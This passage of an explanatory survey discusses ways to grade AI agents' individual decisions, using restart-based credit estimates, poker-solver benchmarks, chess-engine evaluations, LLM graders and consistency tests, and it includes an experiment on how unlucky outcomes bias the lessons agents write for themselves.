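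credit = average score after the action − average score after an alternative

Credit differs from the loss because it compares an action with a randomly chosen alternative instead of the best one. A poor action can therefore earn positive credit if the alternatives are worse. Credit has to be measured again as the model learns, because the policy that finishes the runs changes.

One pair of runs can only give a difference of −1, 0 or 1, which is too coarse to grade a single decision. Meng and colleagues can still train on these differences because the noise averages out over many decisions. To save computation, they predict the credit of every action, check a random sample with restarts, and correct the predictions as in the formula for random expert checks. They tested the estimates at 2,000 decision points, with 256 repetitions at each, in a small environment where they could calculate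 the exact credit. The typical error was 0.116 for the predictions alone and 0.067 with the correction.

The trained model gave complete answers to 56.7% of questions on one benchmark, compared with 52.5% for a method that used the same amount of replay without the correction. The restarts roughly doubled the computation for the same amount of ordinary training experience. Meng and colleagues note that restarts require tools whose state can be restored exactly, which rules out most live services and any action that can't be undone.

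*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes a method that avoids restarts. It samples several possible actions, uses one model to predict what the agent would see after each, and uses another to estimate the chance of success from there. Both models use what the agent has seen, not the simulator's hidden state, so the estimates don't depend on hindsight. Prediction errors only add noise in luck correction, but they matter more here because a wrong estimate makes the grade wrong.

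### Solver answers and chess engines

An evaluator who already knows the right action can grade a decision from one reply, without restarts. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em, each labeled with the best action found by poker solvers, programs that approximate an equilibrium. A model's score is the share of situations where it picks the solver's action. GPT-4 scored highest among the models tested without further training, at 53.55%.

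A solver often mixes several actions, so Zhuang and colleagues kept only situations where it takes one action more than half the time. This still leaves questions with more than one good answer. If the solver bets 60% of the time and checks 40%, the two actions should have practically the same expected value, because an equilibrium policy only mixes between equally good actions. A model that checks loses almost no expected value but is marked wrong. A model that copied the solver's policy exactly would score only 60% on such questions.

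The score also weights all errors equally, so folding a hand that is barely worth a call counts the same as folding a pair of aces. Sattiraju points out in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* that PokerBench does not publish the expected value of each action, so an evaluator cannot calculate how much expected value an error loses without rerunning a solver.

Sattiraju tested seven newer models on all 11,000 situations. GPT-5 mini did best, choosing the right type of action 59.9% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did worst with 27.0%. The ranking changed with the type of action the solver chose. Qwen2.5-7B scored highest in situations where the solver calls, because it calls almost regardless of its cards, and lowest everywhere else. Sattiraju concludes that a single score hides several skills. The evidence is mixed, since a statistical search for separate skills found no stable ones, and they appeared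 only when Sattiraju specified the categories in advance. Seven models are also very few for this kind of analysis.

Zhuang and colleagues found that versions of their own trained models with higher PokerBench scores beat versions with lower scores. The link seems much weaker between unrelated models. GPT-5 mini, which scored highest of the seven models Sattiraju tested, came last in the Game Arena poker tournament, losing 94.9 BB/100. The tournament used two-player poker and different opponents, so the comparison is rough, but such a large gap is hard to explain if PokerBench measures general poker skill.

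Chess moves are easier to grade because the game has no hidden information or chance, so a grader looking back has the same information the player had. For their tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the chess program Stockfish evaluate the positions and converted its evaluations into chances of winning. The drop in a player's chance of winning after a move estimates the loss from that move. Averaged over many games, the models' chances stayed roughly level in the opening and separated in the middle of the game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview pulled steadily ahead, while the Claude 4.5 models and DeepSeek V3.2 fell steadily behind. The final results alone would not have shown when the weaker models lost ground.

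### Language-model graders and tests of consistency

Most tasks have no solver or engine, so many evaluators use a language model as a grader instead. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, GPT-4.1-mini graded 20 pieces of poker reasoning from each of five models. It gave each piece 0 to 2 points for using game theory instead of rules of thumb, for getting the facts right, and for choosing an action that matched the reasoning.

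| Model, in Leduc hold'em | Game theory | Facts | Action matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

Such a grader can find errors that a solver's answer would not explain. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, correctly reasoned that a ten and a three were weak and that it should fold, and then raised. But the points measure how good the reasoning looks, not how many chips the decision lost. The researchers report that the grader agreed closely with people on 20 professional-style examples, but all 20 got full marks, and good examples are probably the easiest to agree on. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, was also grading its own reasoning. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues object that human and machine graders apply inconsistent standards and tend to prefer longer answers.

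o4-mini had the best average grade but lost an average of 2.6 chips over 100-hand matches against four poker programs, while GPT-4.1-mini won an average of 14.0. Luck could easily produce that difference in so few hands, so the chip results neither confirm nor contradict the grades.

Helzner proposes a test that requires no right answers at all. It asks whether an agent's choices fit together, as they would if the agent had some set of beliefs and preferences and maximised expected utility. Expected utility is expected value with outcomes weighted by how much the agent wants them. If uₐ is the expected utility of option a, the model assumes that

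P(choose a) = exp(α · uₐ) / Σ exp(α · u_b)

α measures how sensitive the agent is to expected utility. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it chooses the best option more often. If two options have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.6, an agent with α = 5 picks the better option 82% of the time, and an agent with α = 10 picks it 95% of the time.

Helzner estimated α for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at different sampling temperatures, on insurance claims and on bets about urns with partly unknown contents. Temperature had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The method also estimates the models' beliefs and preferences, but the choices gave much less information about those than about α.

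This test is useful when nobody knows the right answer, as with the insurance claims. But an agent can be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. An agent that wrongly believes the worse export tool works 95% of the time maximises its expected utility by calling that tool every time. It would get a high α while losing 0.3 on every decision.

### Mistakes that appear only across many decisions

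Some policies are bad even though none of their individual decisions loses expected value. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in poker. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium policy would never take and that loses value against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an action that the equilibrium policy also takes, but too often or too rarely.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. Every choice has an expected value of zero against this policy, so no single choice can be an expected-value mistake. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices can always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round.

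An evaluator could not find this mistake by grading one round. The player would need about 31 rounds before the extra rocks typically exceeded the 95% margin of error. With a language model, the evaluator can ask for the same decision many times in new sessions. This takes much less work than restarting runs because no run has to be finished.

The small game with Ann and Ben works the same way. If Ben calls two-thirds of Ann's bets, a queen is worth −1 chip to her whether she bluffs or checks. She could bluff with half of her queens instead of a third, and none of her decisions would have a loss. But if Ben notices and calls every bet, her average result falls from 1/3 of a chip to 1/4. To measure a frequency mistake, the evaluator must calculate how much the best possible opponent could win against the whole policy.

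GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt, so scores against it reflect only expected-value mistakes. Frequency mistakes don't hurt an agent choosing an export tool either, because the tools don't adapt if it always picks the same one. They would hurt an agent that checks payments for fraud, since criminals could learn which payments it never checks.

### How one unlucky result affects the next decision

An agent that grades its own past decisions by their outcomes may make worse decisions later. Nakayashiki's experiment measured this in a setting where the better decision was known. For each of the 256 tasks, Nakayashiki wrote four versions of a previous run, one for each combination of tool choice (better or worse) and result (success or failure). The models wrote lessons from these runs using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published system that gives agents a memory of past runs. ReasoningBank uses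 one instruction after a success and another after a failure.

The new session that chose the next tool received the previous result and one item from memory: the lesson from that run, the lesson from the version with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained instruction to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki registered the design and analysis in advance and collected 90,084 valid answers.

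The failure and the lesson from it increased worse choices only in combination. After the better tool failed, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson from that failure, but only 0.4% of the time with the lesson from a success or an irrelevant fact. When the previous result was a success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time with the lesson from a failure. Lucky successes did little harm. After the worse tool had worked by chance, the models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact.

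Bad luck affected the next choice of six of the 11 models. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| Model | ReasoningBank lesson | Irrelevant fact | Lesson with added note | One instruction for both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
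| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna chose it 4.7 and 3.1 percentage points more often with the lesson, but neither increase passed the stricter of Nakayashiki's two statistical tests. The results for individual models are exploratory. Each model also wrote the lessons it later read, so a high rate of choosing the worse tool could come from writing bad lessons or from following them too readily.

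The worse tool was always at least 15 percentage points less reliable than the better one. If the success rates in the log still held, Qwen 3.8 Max's choices would have lowered its success rate after such a failure by at least 5.9 points.

Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instruction for failures may be partly responsible, because it asks the model to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that the decision was flawed. The last two columns of the table are consistent with this. Adding a note to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome reduced the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction after both successes and failures, with permission to change nothing, reduced it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

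All the failures in the experiment were temporary, so ignoring them was the right response. Nakayashiki did not test permanent tool failures, which an agent with either instruction might be slower to notice.
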